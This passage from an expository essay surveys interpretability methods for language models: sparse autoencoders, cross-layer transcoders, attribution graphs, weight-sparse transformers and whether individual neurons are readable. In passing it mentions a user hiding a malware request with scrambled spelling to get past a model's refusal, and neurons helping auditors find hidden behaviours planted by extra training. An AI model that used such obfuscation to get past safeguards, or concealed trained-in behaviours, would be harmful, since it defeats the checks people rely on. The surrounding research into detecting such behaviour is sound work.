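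A data scientist who knew how the researchers had prepared the data might make this correction, but a patient who read "64%" would have no reason to. All three texts could match the card exactly and still give her a badly exaggerated idea of her risk. The problem is the choice of comparison group, as in the waterfall charts and the credit letters, but here she would need to know about the training data to notice it.

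A hospital could easily add some safeguards. It could let patients open the clinician's version and the card, so that a patient who knows more than her label suggests could use them. It could also require all three texts to name the same main factor and to agree on which factors raised the estimate. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) take a related approach with PONTE. This system repeatedly checks and adjusts its explanations with a person involved, while others rely on one well-written prompt.

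Any such system also needs a test of what its readers understand. Musicco and colleagues asked their five lay readers whether they understood the factors behind each prediction, and the average rating was 4.2 out of 5. The researchers could instead have asked which factors raised the prediction and which lowered it, and checked the answers against the card.

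## Diagrams of a language model's internal steps for researchers

Many of the MATH failures that Tan and colleagues studied stayed unexplained because the errors arose in the model's calculations, not from any word in the prompt. To explain such an error, researchers have to describe the steps between the input and the output. They will accept far more detail than a patient or a loan applicant would, but they still need a selective explanation.

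A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each token. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which outputs one number, its activation. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand, because many neurons responded to several unrelated things. A diagram that labeled every neuron and drew arrows between them would therefore be hard to interpret. The usual explanation for these mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

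### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It describes a layer's activations as a sum of learned patterns, called features, with only a few active at a time. (Features in earlier sections were mostly parts of the input, whereas these are inside the model.) If *x* is the list of activations, *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i* and *h*ᵢ is how active that feature is, the simplest kind of training makes

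‖*x* − Σ *h*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *h*ᵢ

as small as possible on average over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the features' activity, which can't be negative.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has learned three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from the first two features, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 5. The penalty is lower for the third because 5 is less than 3 + 4. A concept that the model spreads across both neurons can therefore get its own feature.

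If λ is zero, nothing pushes the autoencoder towards the shorter description, and a real one would use too many features for anyone to follow. If λ is 1, the third feature's activity falls from 5 to 4.5, and if λ is 10, it falls to zero and the description is empty. Inaccuracy was a serious problem for early autoencoders. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting just one of the best available into a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

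A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They also changed the sparsity cost to

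λ Σ tanh(*c* × ‖*d*ᵢ‖ × *h*ᵢ),

where *c* is a constant. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features.

The Anthropic researchers trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. The researchers generally aimed for the low hundreds of active features per token because early trials suggested that this made the diagrams readable.

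### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

The researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. On a set of test prompts that left out the easiest predictions, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time. To correct for this, the researchers add "error nodes" for each prompt, which supply whatever the features miss. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the graph explains little if the error nodes are large.

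With these parts fixed, each feature has a linear effect on later ones. Each arrow from one feature to another has a value, which is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers next prune the diagram. They ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and scale the weights entering each node to add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. Suppose the output gets 40% of its input directly from a "Digital" feature and 60% from a "say DAG" feature, which gets half of its input from "Digital". The influence of "Digital" is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

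Researchers keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the arrows that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 arrows. The table shows how different cut-offs change the graph for another invented acronym.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
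| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for, with error nodes and pruned nodes counted as missing. By this measure, the default graph here leaves 30% of that input unexplained.

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues display them in an interactive viewer, where a researcher can trace a path, group similar nodes in one box, and click a node to see details of its feature.

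### Labels, groups and what gets left out

The finished diagram for "DAG" has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features that respond to these words activate others that promote D, A and G in the right positions. Those then activate features that promote the whole token "DAG". Another group of features represents being inside an acronym. The word "National" has very little influence in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the diagram doesn't explain.

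The researchers computed the features, arrows and ranking, but wrote most of the text themselves. They labelled each feature by reading passages that activated it, sometimes starting from an automatic label. They also decided which features to group together. For example, they put three features that responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts in one box, because only the initial D mattered here. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every situation.

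The researchers also chose the pruning cut-offs by hand. For their simplified diagrams, they often left out parts they considered necessary but boring, such as features that recognise a maths problem. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. The 80% figure therefore applies to the pruned graph, not the simplified diagrams that most readers see.

Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers studied addition, they thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label by charting the feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The same check is not possible for refusals, because nobody can list every request that a model might refuse. The box labelled with Michael Jordan's name also included a feature that responded more strongly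 to "synergy" than to Jordan.

### Checking the graph by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. For the acronym, they reversed the activity of all the features in one box at a time. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted.

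When the researchers gave Haiku 36 + 59 and reversed its features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although last digits of 6 and 6 would give an answer ending in 2. The graph correctly identified features that control the last digit, but the researchers couldn't reliably use it to predict the new digit.

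Across 20 prompts, the graph's ranking of how strongly features influence each other had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. Some of that agreement is automatic because, when attention is fixed, a direct arrow and the matching experiment use the same weights, so only the indirect effects provide a real test. The replacement model's responses to a change also diverge from the original model's. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), and the differences grew over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

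Some graphs leave out the interesting step. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. The graphs also work poorly on unusual prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

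The graph also shows only active features, but an inactive one can be important, as the absence of fever is in diagnosing a cold. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To find these suppressed features, the researchers had to supply a foil, so they compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin.

Cross-layer features also shorten the paths through the graphs, which may make the graphs less faithful. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, against 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this process, which may occur in the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*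 reports the same fault in a toy model whose workings were known. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour.

### Putting the sparsity in the model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained the model itself to be readable, so they didn't need a replacement for it. A transcoder limits how many features are active, but each feature can still connect to many others. Gao and colleagues limited the connections instead. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

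The researchers trained the models on Python code, then gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected nodes) that could still do the task when they froze every other node at its average activation. At the same accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

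One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects either kind of opening mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

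Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It counts opening brackets by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Using the circuit to predict errors they had not yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood it than a plausible label would be.

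Readable models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had picked because they looked simple.

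*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that the search could find circuits the model wasn't using. In a nonsense task where the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

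In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", to match the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. A researcher who relied on one of these circuits would have predicted the model's answers to those sentences incorrectly.

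The replication switched unused nodes off completely. Gao and colleagues instead froze them at their averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The replication's results count against the search method, but not against training with sparse weights or against the bracket circuit, whose predictions came true in the full model. Later work found other signs that sparse weights help. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

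### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

If researchers could read ordinary neurons, they might not need transcoders or specially trained models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they mostly can. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each direction as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model, though it used a different measure.

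Cammarata thinks researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image classifier in 2019. The network seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons for later use, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that many other neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Whether that counts as one job or several depends on how broadly the reader defines a job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

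Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell whether a passage would activate it with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, which would rarely have much to do with the neuron's subject. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

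Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The connection is "John", which the neuron promotes in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single function, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions.

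The case for learned features rests partly on Ameisen and colleagues' own comparison, in which transcoders clearly beat neurons on every measure, even after the researchers removed the neurons' weak activations. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and built a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons. Both results can be true, since the two teams compared neurons with different kinds of learned features.

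A diagram made of neurons might not be short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number, which determines how much a reader has to follow, rose about twentyfold. Even in Tigges and colleagues' test, the model kept 320 neurons in every layer for each token, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' small model had an average of 88 active features across all its layers. This is only a rough comparison because the models differ and the transcoder loses more accuracy.

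Good evidence from 2026 suggests that neurons are much more readable than researchers thought in 2023. Building the graph from neurons would also remove the worry that a transcoder computes the same output in a different way from the model. But researchers would still have to prune the graph, label its nodes and decide which ones to group.

### Use by people outside the original teams

People outside Anthropic can also make attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for open models, with a viewer hosted by the website Neuronpedia. The library lets users build a graph, annotate it and test it by changing features. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic and four other organisations. Others have tried to automate the labelling and grouping of features, though *Automated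 circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports evidence only from short factual prompts on one small model.

Neurons have also been tested on more practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

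Making a graph or finding a useful neuron is different from understanding a diagram that somebody else made. To test that understanding, researchers could give colleagues a finished attribution graph and ask them to predict what the model would do if one box were switched off or the prompt changed. They shouldn't rely on asking whether the graph makes sense, since the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied felt confident about much simpler charts that they had misread.
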